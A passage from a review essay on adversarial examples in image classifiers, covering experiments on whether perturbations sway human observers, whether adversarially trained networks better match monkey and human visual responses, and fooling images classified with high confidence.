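These attacks aimed at any wrong answer, and the object people recognised was the one already in the photograph. The dispute with Ilyas and colleagues is about patterns that belong to the *target* class, for which there is less evidence. Averaged perturbations from Siamese cat towards tiger brought out orange fur and stripes, and those from hen towards cock enlarged and reddened the crest. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, Menn and colleagues expect the changes to cancel, because there are many ways to make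 one resemble the other and each network produces a different one. They suggest that recognisable features partly explain why networks learn from images that look mislabelled, but they did not train networks on such images with the recognisable features removed.

Averaging also discards whatever is specific to each network, which may include predictive patterns that nobody would recognise. Gorton and Lewis suggest a different reason why the perturbations look noisy, which is that features share neurons. An attack could slightly raise many features at once, and together they could look like static even if each made sense alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest this might also explain the mislabelled-image result, but they did not test it on that experiment.

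In 2026 Mouton and colleagues still described non-robust features in medical images as generally uninterpretable, and wondered whether a physician should rely on a diagnosis based on them. That description is fair for the output of a single network. When they mapped which pixels of a kidney scan most affected a standard network's answer, the map looked almost like noise, while a robust network's map concentrated on the relevant anatomy. But the averaged perturbations show that looking like noise is poor evidence that a pattern contains nothing recognisable. Some non-robust features may be incomprehensible, but others are not, so "too faint for people to notice" is a better description.

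## Whether adversarial perturbations affect human observers

A pattern that people do not notice could still influence their answers. For years after 2013, researchers assumed that adversarial perturbations had no effect on people, because they still saw the original object when they looked at the images. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) noted in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that nobody had thoroughly tested this assumption, and ran an experiment with 38 participants.

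### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. They searched for perturbations that lowered the average loss for the wrong label across ten convolutional networks. A simulated retina in front of the networks blurred each picture more towards its edges, as the eye does. Without it, the limited change allowed to each picture could have gone into fine detail that people cannot see.

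The photographs came in three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The attack pushed each picture towards the other class in its pair, and the experiment used only perturbed pictures that fooled all ten networks. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. Participants could see the perturbations, but anyone who had time to look still recognized a perturbed cat as a cat.

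Participants saw each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, or masks, of 20 milliseconds each. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make so few mistakes with unlimited time that a small effect would be hard to detect. The short exposure and the masks also limit the brain's feedback processing, which standard networks lack.

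People may make more mistakes on perturbed pictures than on clean ones only because the perturbation makes the pictures harder to see, as any noise would. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the perturbation upside down in some trials before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version is just as strong, but it no longer lines up with the animal in the photograph and hardly affects networks. Any mistakes people make with the upright version beyond those they make with the flipped one must therefore come from how the perturbation lines up with the picture.

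The perturbation might cause errors merely by covering the ears or muzzle that distinguish a cat from a dog. To address this, some trials had no right answer. Participants saw, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "cat" or "dog", this time by 40 steps, and still had to press one of the two buttons. Since an aeroplane has no ears or muzzle to cover, if people choose "dog" more often when the perturbation is aimed at "dog", the perturbation must have added something that favours that answer.

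People chose the perturbation's target class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, and most often for the spider and snake pair. The bias was stronger when they answered quickly.

The perturbations also caused errors when the right answer was available. An early version of the paper has 91 sets of answers, because most participants worked with more than one pair of classes. Accuracy was lower on perturbed pictures than on clean ones in 69 of these sets, and lower than on pictures with the flipped perturbation in 61. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and estimated that error rates with upright and flipped perturbations differed by 4 to 9 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval, like the other ranges for people below).

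The difference was far larger for networks. Two networks outside the attacked ensemble labelled 85% to 95% of the pictures correctly with the flipped perturbation and 6% to 17% with the upright one, depending on the pair of classes. Their accuracy fell by 72 to 89 points, even though one of them had been trained adversarially. The ten attacked networks can't be used for comparison, because the selection of images guaranteed that all of them failed.

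### What happens without the time limit

A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, objected that cats and dogs look alike when seen briefly, and that people normally have more time. The similarity may have made people easier to sway, but it cannot by itself explain the results, because it affects the flipped trials equally, and in the trials without a right answer the perturbations targeted each class equally often.

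The point about viewing time is harder to answer. In slides from September 2018, Elsayed and colleagues wrote that the transfer to people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. In their example, four of six people called a perturbed image of a spider a snake after a brief look, but none of 13 did after a long one. In a later talk, *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) called the perturbations "very obvious to humans" and named the dependence on brief viewing as a limitation.

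One picture is weak evidence that the effect disappears when people can look for longer, and a larger test suggests that some of it remains. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog trials online with 50 people and no time limit. Participants got 13.5% of the perturbed pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the control pictures. They were usually right, but the gap of 4.6 points is within the range found for brief exposures. Veerabadran and colleagues take this as a sign that the perturbations may work partly by obscuring the animal, which could happen even if people and networks see differently. The trials with no right answer show that obscuring is not the whole explanation.

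### Asking which picture looks more like a cat

When people have plenty of time to look at a photograph of a vase, a perturbation that faintly suggests a cat won't change what they say it shows. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore showed participants two versions of the same photograph side by side, with different perturbations, and asked which one looked more like a cat. Both versions show the vase equally well, so any consistent preference must come from the perturbations. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant chose.

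The perturbations came from an ensemble of six networks and changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the 255 steps. Since people took part on their own computers, the perturbations had to keep working when the picture was rotated, shifted or resized. About 100 people took part for each target class or pair of classes. Each completed 96 real trials and eight checks with an obvious answer.

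The table gives the average over the four perturbation sizes for each pairwise experiment, with the 2018 experiment for comparison.

| What people compared | Largest change (of 255) | Viewing time | Participants | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pictures, upright or flipped perturbation (2018) | 32 | 63 or 71 ms | 38 | 4 to 9 points more errors |
| A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | 2 to 16 | Unlimited | 389 | 3 to 5 points above 50% |
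| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 2 to 16 | Unlimited | 396 | 5 to 7 points above 50% |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 2 to 16 | Unlimited | 389 | 5 to 7 points above 50% |

Cats and trucks are examples from the several classes tested. The bias appeared for every class, though it was larger for some than others, and it grew with the size of the perturbation.

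Each comparison leaves open an alternative explanation that another rules out. People might judge a cat more cat-like just because the perturbation sharpened it, but that cannot happen when the photograph shows an omelette. With the mirrored control, people might pick whichever picture looks more distorted, and the properly aligned perturbations were in fact more visible. A separate control experiment indicated that visible distortion did not drive the choices. The comparison of "cat" with "truck" gives further evidence, because participants saw the same pair under both questions. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would choose it as both "more cat-like" and "more truck-like", and the two answers would cancel out, but people's choices shifted with the question.

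This last comparison is weak because the question hardly makes sense. It also always paired an animal with a man-made object: sheep with chair, dog with bottle, cat with truck, and elephant with clock. People may therefore have responded to a general difference, such as curved versus straight edges, rather than to anything specific to cats. In his talk, Elsayed described an earlier version of the experiment in which pictures perturbed towards "cat" and "dog" had only a small and unreliable effect. He suggested that the two animals share too many features.

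### How small the effect is

With changes of at most two steps per pixel value, people's choices in the comparison of two targets agreed with the perturbation 52% of the time, 2 points above chance. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author, put the bias for perturbations of this size at about 2 to 3 points in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. The choices of a network not used to compute the perturbations agreed with them 85.3% of the time, about 35 points above chance.

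A bias of 2 points is far too small to detect in one person. If the four perturbation sizes were equally common, each participant made 24 choices at the smallest size, and someone guessing at random would often score 10 points above or below 50%. All 389 participants together made about 9,300 such choices, and random guessing across that many would rarely give a result more than 1 point from 50%. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is still weak. Some of the weakness may come from inattentive participants, whose random answers pull the average towards 50%, though Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

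People and networks also differed in which pictures affected them most. Across the three experiments, the picture-by-picture correlation between people's bias and an outside network's bias was between 0.13 and 0.29. This is evidence of some shared sensitivity, but how strongly a perturbed picture affects a network is a poor guide to how strongly it will affect a person.

The shared sensitivity also does not seem to depend on convolution. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the comparison of two targets with perturbations from convolutional networks and from vision transformers. People's choices agreed with the convolutional networks' perturbations 51.5% of the time and with the transformers' 52.5% of the time, a difference that could be chance. When people saw one perturbation of each kind, both aimed at the same class, they chose the transformer's as the better likeness more often, by 10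 to 13 percentage points. The transformer perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer pictures with stronger edges in the perturbation. The simulated retina made no clear difference in these experiments. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images, whatever the details of the network's architecture.

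### Biased judgments and changed percepts

An adversarial perturbation could change what a person sees, so that someone looking at a vase sees a cat. Or it could bias a judgment, so that someone who still recognizes the vase is slightly more likely to pick that picture when forced to say which picture is more like a cat. Only the first effect would match what happens to a network, which gives the wrong label with high confidence without any restriction on its choices.

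The pairwise experiments found a bias in people's judgments. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, write that neither picture looked anything like a cat and that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, participants made few errors even at the largest perturbation size of 16. A rate of 52% could arise without anyone seeing a cat, either because the perturbation decided 4% of the choices and the rest were random, or because it very slightly biased every choice.

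The 2018 experiment is more ambiguous. In one of its most striking cases, all seven people who briefly saw a certain perturbed image of a dog called it a cat, compared with two of seven for the unaltered photograph. They may have seen a cat, or they may have glimpsed only fur and guessed, with the perturbation influencing the guess. The responses cannot distinguish these possibilities because participants had only two buttons. A "Cannot tell" button would have helped. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with one, because a forced choice mixes recognition with lucky guesses once an image has lost most of its information.

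It is also hard to define a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the clean photograph, and they assume that the perturbation is too small to change the true class. They check that assumption against the judgment of people with unlimited time. If those people also said "cat", one could conclude that the picture now shows a cat and that nobody had made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to fool people who have no time limit will need a better standard of truth than human labels.

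The same difficulty affects a result that seems to contradict theirs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images from common attacks do fool people, and warns that the label used to score the network then no longer matches what people see. People may share the network's weakness, or the attack may have changed the picture enough to make the original label wrong, in which case the network's answer isn't clearly an error.

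### What is left of the premise about people

The premise that images computed to mislead networks do not mislead people is still roughly true of the labels people give when they can take their time. Reznik and colleagues still wrote in November 2026 that small perturbations leave an image "perceptually unchanged" to people. The premise is false if it means that the perturbations have no effect on people, so an argument that networks respond to something human vision ignores altogether goes too far. The difference in behaviour, 35 points against 2, is still large, and it supports the weaker claim that networks give such patterns far more weight than people do.

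The 2018 and 2023 papers are not independent replications of the human effect, because they share seven authors and the first experiment in the later paper is the 2018 one. Some newer studies with human participants address different questions. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether a picture was perturbed, which tests whether they notice the perturbation rather than what object they see. Reznik and colleagues tested 60 people in 2026, but with images computed from robust networks, which are a separate case.

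None of these experiments could establish the second reading, that human vision has no weakness of this kind, because every perturbation was computed on networks and only then tested on people. Weak transfer is poor evidence of immunity. In the 2013 transfer experiments, some networks that looked nearly immune to small perturbations computed on another network misclassified every digit when the perturbations were computed on them directly.

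People may be in the same position as those networks. In an experiment that Veerabadran and colleagues describe, Yuan and colleagues (2020) came somewhat closer to attacking a brain directly. They trained a network to reproduce the responses of face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys, then used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. Both monkeys and people responded to the altered pictures as the network predicted. But the changes were easy to see, so it is still unknown whether changes as small as those that fool networks could make a person see the wrong object.

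## Whether adversarially trained networks are closer to human perception

Elsayed and colleagues computed their perturbations on standard networks, which respond to faint patterns that people hardly use. A robust network ignores most of those patterns, so a perturbation has to change other features to mislead it. If people also rely on those features, making a network robust should bring its remaining sensitivities closer to those of people.

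### Gradients that resemble objects

The first sign that adversarially trained networks may be closer to human perception came from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which plotted gradients showing how strongly each pixel of a photograph affects the loss. The plot looks like random noise for a standard network, but for adversarially trained networks it follows edges and other features that people would notice.

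The difference is clearer when an algorithm follows the gradient for many steps to raise the score of a chosen class. With a standard network, the result is usually a grainy version of the original photograph, while with an adversarially trained one it resembles the class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same resemblance with randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label is used. The resemblance therefore probably comes from robustness itself rather than from adversarial training in particular.

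Making a network more robust does not always bring it closer to human perception. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares gradients with a separate estimate of the direction in which a picture becomes more typical of the training images. The two grow more alike as robustness increases, then less alike in extremely robust networks. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims that robust networks are more humanlike rested mostly on researchers looking at images, not on experiments with participants.

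### Perturbations that change people's answers

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested 119 people recruited online. They computed image perturbations using four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards, then chose among nine animal classes, such as dog, frog and crab, with no time limit.

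The main results concern perturbations with an L2 size of up to 30. Spread evenly over a picture, a perturbation of size 30 changes each pixel value by about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale, five times the usual limit for attacks on ImageNet networks. Gaziv and colleagues call this small because two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and because people still recognise objects through random noise of size 30.

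Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people. Perturbations of size 30 from the network adversarially trained with a budget of 3 made people choose a different class about 90% of the time. When the perturbation aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, up to the same total change, had no such effect. The perturbations in the 2018 experiment could reach a size of 48.7, yet affected people far less.

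The disruption varied little with viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Targeting also worked on kinds of photographs the network had not trained on. When the images started from pictures on the internet and social media, people chose the target 55% of the time.

People needed a perturbation about twice as large to make as many errors as a second robust network trained from different random weights. Perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 1 affected people less than those from the network trained with an intermediate budget. Perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 10 also affected people less for a given size. This fits the finding that gradients look most meaningful at an intermediate level of robustness.

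Perturbations of size 30 from adversarially trained networks changed how people classified most of the photographs tested. Many researchers had believed that no photograph could be changed this way by a small perturbation, because people tolerate random noise and perturbations from standard networks. Gaziv and colleagues leave open whether every photograph has a "wormhole", a small change that moves people's answers to another class, and whether the same wormholes work on everybody.

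It is less clear that the participants were making mistakes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) had noted in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* that an L2 budget above 20 is large enough to change people's answers by pasting the target object into the picture. A perturbation of 30 might likewise add real dog features, and someone who answers "dog" may be describing the picture correctly. *L-WISE* (2024), which uses perturbations to strengthen the correct class and so help people learn difficult categories, includes, for example, an enhanced photograph in which something like a second antelope appears in the foreground.

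This objection weakens the claim that human vision is fragile, but it matters less for the comparison with networks, because people and robust networks both label the same altered picture "dog", whether or not that is an error. All four networks share one convolutional architecture, so the difference between them must come from their training.

### How sensitive a monkey's neurons are

In monkeys, researchers can come closer to attacking the visual system directly. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT), each containing several neighbouring neurons. They fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the recordings and used it to compute the image perturbation that should change each site's firing most. Then they showed the monkey the altered pictures, refitted the network to the new recordings, and repeated the process over six days.

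They defined a site's sensitivity as

the largest change in its response within the budget ÷ the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary photographs,

averaged over photographs. Units near the end of a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly *less* sensitive than the neurons. Better attacks could only widen this second gap, because Guo and colleagues had exact gradients for the networks but only an approximate model of the neurons. Between the second and the sixth day, as the model improved, the measured effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold.

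Small perturbations could overturn the neurons' preferences. One site fired most for pressure gauges and least for dogs, but a perturbation of size 2.5 made it respond to a dog as strongly as it normally did to a gauge. Across 17 sites, the average perturbation size was 4.0, which is less than three steps per pixel value. In a separate test, people detected perturbations of size 1 with 51% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

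Guo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why primate vision seems so robust when its neurons are so sensitive. Recognition may be less robust than it seems, or the brain may correct the errors when it combines signals from many neurons. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, see no paradox, because a robust system can have sensitive parts. If a decision depends on the average response of 1,000 neurons and a perturbation strongly affects only one of them, the average hardly changes. Guo and colleagues did not test what the monkey recognised, so their result does not show whether its perception is robust.

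### Steering neurons with altered pictures

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to control about ten IT sites at once in three monkeys. They aimed to raise the activity of chosen sites without disturbing the others, and used a robust ResNet-50 to help make nearly imperceptible changes to pictures. The altered pictures shifted activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average, where a site's normal range spans about 4. This shift was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects.

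The network predicted stronger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed, but this doesn't necessarily mean it has the wrong features. In a simulation where units from the same network stood in for monkey neurons, imperfect fitting alone made control about five times less precise than predicted.

That experiment had no standard network for comparison. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 as models of face-selective regions of IT in two macaques. Both networks predicted the responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 graded steps, meant to lower or raise a site's firing by set amounts. The table gives the correlation between intended and actual firing, averaged over five sites per monkey.

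| Monkey | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second | 0.308 | 0.711 |

The robust network's alterations emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's changed local textures such as hair and fur. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes an expansion of the work to five macaques and ten networks. The adversarially trained networks, which included a vision transformer as well as a ResNet, consistently gave the intended control. Prince and others reported in 2026 that robust networks control neurons better, which Reznik and colleagues cite as evidence that these networks match biological vision more closely.

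Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a network can predict neurons well and still fail to control them. Suppose a neuron's response equals x₁, a coarse property of the picture with a standard deviation of 1. A fitted model predicts x₁ + 5x₂, where x₂ is an independent fine detail with a standard deviation of 0.01. On natural photographs, x₂ varies so little that predictions correlate with responses at 0.999. But the direction that raises the prediction fastest is mostly x₂, and a change of size 1 in that direction raises the prediction by 5.1 and the neuron's response by only 0.2.

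This is much like Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. It also explains why, in the larger study, some networks whose own pictures fail to control neurons can still predict which pictures made with other networks will succeed. If another network's picture changes x₁, the faulty model predicts its effect correctly.

Standard and robust networks show a similar difference when used as models of the human brain. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted both kinds of network to brain scans of four people. Both predicted the scans about equally well, but a perturbation of size 5 changed the predictions of the standard networks far more. McNeal and Ratan Murty treat stability as a sign that a network is like the brain. This is doubtful for single neurons, since the monkey recordings show that they respond to perturbations of this size.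 A brain scan pools so many neurons, though, that its signal may be steadier. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures.

Some studies also find that robust networks predict neural responses better than standard networks do. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found this in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* tested several measures of how well networks cope with unfamiliar images, and only adversarial robustness predicted how well a network fitted the responses of monkey neurons to naturalistic pictures.

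### Decision variable correlation

Qian, Geisler and Wei reached a less favourable result in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. Their method compares how two observers, each a monkey or a network, sort pictures into two classes, such as cars and boats:

1. Record each observer's internal activity for every picture, using neurons for a monkey and the second-to-last layer for a network.
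2. Compress the activity to 25 numbers per picture, and find the direction that best separates cars from boats.
3. Read off each picture's position along that direction. This is its decision variable, which measures how car-like the picture is for that observer.
4. Correlate the two observers' decision variables within each class, and average over all classes and pairs of classes.

A high correlation means that both observers find the same cars boat-like. Both could be good at telling cars from boats without their judgments correlating highly, because the comparison is only among cars.

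Noise in the recordings would lower the correlation, so Qian and colleagues correct for it. They split each observer's neurons or units into halves and measure how well the halves agree. In simplified form,

corrected correlation = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB),

where r_AB is the correlation between observers A and B, and r_AA and r_BB are the correlations between each observer's own halves. A raw correlation of 0.20 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 becomes 0.32.

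The recordings came from 100 neurons each in IT and V4, the area before IT, in two macaques shown 3,200 pictures in eight classes.

| Observers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey and the other | 0.57 |
| Standard networks and monkeys | 0.29 |
| Robust networks and monkeys | 0.27 |
| Networks trained on larger image sets and monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks and one another | 0.69 |

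Adversarial training did not bring the networks closer to the monkeys, although it made networks with different architectures much more alike. Among 43 standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys less, with a correlation of −0.70. The benchmark of 0.57 is rough because it comes from a single pair of animals, but the lack of any gain from adversarial training does not depend on it.

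### Why the measures disagree

Guo and colleagues' measure captures only how much a response changes. Two systems can be equally sensitive to different patterns, so equal sensitivity is weak evidence that they are alike. The experiments on people's answers and on steering neurons also test the direction of the change, and robust networks clearly do better in those experiments.

Those experiments test what happens when a picture is changed in a direction computed from a network. Decision variable correlation instead compares how observers rank unperturbed pictures. Two people might agree that adding a hull makes a car more boat-like, yet disagree about which of 400 ordinary cars looks most like a boat. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only within a small distance of its training images and does not directly determine where category boundaries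 lie farther away. Even near a photograph, the network's likeness to human perception may be partial. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) found in tests with 25 people that a robust network's advantage shrank when images were varied in its deep layers instead of in pixels.

The measures also differ in how they use a network's features. To predict or steer neurons, researchers first choose weights that fit the network's features to the recordings. Decision variable correlation instead uses the direction that works best for the task in each observer, without fitting one observer to another. A network could therefore contain features much like a monkey's but combine them differently when it separates cars from boats.

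Finally, the studies used different robust networks. Guo and colleagues and both studies led by Gaziv relied mainly on networks trained with L2 budgets. Qian and colleagues took theirs from RobustBench, whose main ImageNet ranking uses L∞ budgets. In the 2023 experiment, Gaziv and colleagues found L∞-trained networks significantly worse at moving people's answers to a chosen class. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in adversarial training. Researchers could check this by applying both kinds of measure to the same networks and neurons.

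## Fooling images classified with high confidence

An adversarial example starts from a picture of something, whereas a fooling image contains no object that people can recognise. A network that labels an altered picture of a bus "ostrich" has mistaken one object for another, when it could have given the correct label, "bus". If it labels a patch of static "lion", its mistake is to report any object, and none of its labels would be correct. The search for a fooling image also has no perturbation budget, because there is no original picture to stay close to.

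### Evolving images for a network

Nguyen and colleagues mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's confidence scores but not its gradients. The program stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random, and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher.

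They represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value mutates independently, which produces something like television static. In the patterned encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, using functions such as sine waves and bell curves. The algorithm mutates this network, so one mutation can affect the whole picture, and the images tend to be symmetrical or repetitive.

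The encoding used to evolve patterned images can also produce recognisable ones. On the website Picbreeder, people evolve such images by choosing the ones they like, and some users have produced pictures of things they could name. AlexNet's top label for these pictures often fitted the name. So the encoding cannot explain why most images evolved for a network were unrecognisable.

The table gives median confidences for the evolved images, with AlexNet's confidence in ordinary photographs for comparison. LeNet is a small convolutional network for reading digits.

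| Images | Network | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | LeNet (MNIST) | 200 | 99.99% |
| Patterned | LeNet (MNIST) | 200 | 99.99% |
| Static | AlexNet (ImageNet) | 20,000 | 21.6% |
| Patterned | AlexNet (ImageNet) | 5,000 | 88.1% |
| Photographs it labelled correctly | AlexNet (ImageNet) | – | 86.7% |
| Photographs it mislabelled | AlexNet (ImageNet) | – | 33.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues had suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because MNIST is small. Static did work less well on AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs, although it still reached 99% confidence for 45 of the 1000 classes. But AlexNet assigned about as much confidence to the patterned images as to photographs it labelled correctly, so the larger training set had not prevented the problem.

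Confidence was lowest for dogs and cats. One possible reason is that ImageNet has many similar breeds, so an image that raises the score for one breed also raises the scores for others, and softmax divides the probability among them.

Gradient ascent also produces fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues started from the mean of the ImageNet images with faint noise added, and followed the gradient for a chosen class until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Shrinking the pixel values slightly at every step made them easier to recognise, and AlexNet's average confidence was then 98.6%.

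### What the images have in common with real objects

Many of the patterned images make some sense once one knows the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. The search rewards only features that distinguish a class from the others, so the images need not include the rest of the object.

Many images also repeat one element, such as the buttons of a remote control. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, confidence often fell. They infer that networks learn parts of objects rather than their overall structure, since a network that had learned the structure should become less confident when a picture has far too many buttons. This is evidence that networks and people use different features, though the drops were small.

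Fooling images can also fool networks they were not evolved for. Two copies of AlexNet with different random initial weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved for one of them. AlexNet matched GoogLeNet's label on 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet. Labels picked at random from 1000 would match about 0.1% of the time. The two copies of AlexNet gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images. The images therefore depend partly on features that networks share and partly on quirks of the network they were evolved for.

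### Retraining on fooling images

Adding fooling images to the training set under their own label gave no lasting protection on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues trained a series of networks, each on the digits plus images that had fooled the earlier ones. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but an evolutionary algorithm still produced new ones that the network classified with a median confidence of 99.15%.

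Retraining with a class for fooling images worked better on ImageNet than on MNIST. After training with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, the network's median confidence in newly evolved patterned images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, it also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the fooling class, so it seems to have learned the style of the patterned encoding rather than the absence of an object. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this style is easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why retraining did not help on MNIST.

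### Confidence far from the training data

The leading explanation in "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" is that these networks are discriminative classifiers, which learn only p(y|X), the probability of each label y given an image X. Such a classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each label. The training photographs fill only a tiny part of each region, so an image can lie deep inside the "lion" region, far from any boundary, and still be far from any picture of a lion.

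Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for networks with the common nonlinear step that replaces negative sums with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. The proof then goes as follows:

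1. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Since there are finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that region, the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to α.
3. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the confidence in the leading label approaches 100%.

With two labels and a gap of α between their scores, confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. The only condition is that no two labels have identical weights in the final region, which almost always holds in practice.

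Hein and colleagues also prove that RBF networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored patterns, give almost equal confidence to every label when an input is far from the training data. RBF networks are discriminative classifiers too, so the hypothesis needs refining. Learning only to separate the classes allows high confidence far from the data, but whether it occurs also depends on how the class scores change with that distance.

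The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have fixed limits, so α cannot grow indefinitely. To test images within those limits, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by a constant until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting images.

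They also found a way to reduce this confidence through training. Half of the images in each training batch were noise, and the training penalised confidence in any label for them. In a stronger version, projected gradient descent first changed each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel value to make the network as confident as possible. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks in their top label, which cannot be lower than 10% with ten classes.

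| Test images | Standard training | Trained with noise | Trained with worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from 100 other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

People see nothing recognizable in the altered noise in the last row, so these are fooling images. All three networks have the same convolutional architecture and make about equally many errors on ordinary images, so convolution does not make a network confident about altered noise. But even the third network was 76.4% confident about photographs from classes it had never learned. Like the retrained AlexNet, it had learned to handle one kind of meaningless picture but had not learned to detect unfamiliar content in general.

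Ordinary adversarial training does not stop networks from classifying fooling images with high confidence. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) started from noise and followed the gradient for a digit. They easily found unrecognisable images that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified with more than 90% confidence.

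### The missing "none of these"

AlexNet has 1000 labels but no "none of these" option. A person looking at static can decline to name an object, unless an experimenter requires a guess. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) attribute fooling images largely to the network being forced to choose a known label.

The forced choice explains why the network gives some label, but not why it is so confident, since it could give each of the 1,000 labels 0.1%. Because the network must choose among these labels, a confidence of 99.99% in "starfish" means that the score for "starfish" is far above the other 999 scores, which can be true of a picture that looks little like a starfish. Rejecting every image below some confidence level is therefore a weak remedy.

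Bendale and Boult instead compared the whole pattern of scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark normally also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, while an image evolved for "hammerhead" may raise that score alone. Their method, OpenMax, replaces softmax:

1. For each class, average the last-layer scores over the training images that the network labels correctly.
2. For a new image, measure how far its scores lie from the averages of its ten highest-scoring classes.
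3. Lower the score of each of these classes according to how unusual that distance is, and give the amount removed to a new label, "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to all 1001 scores, and reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the top probability is too low.

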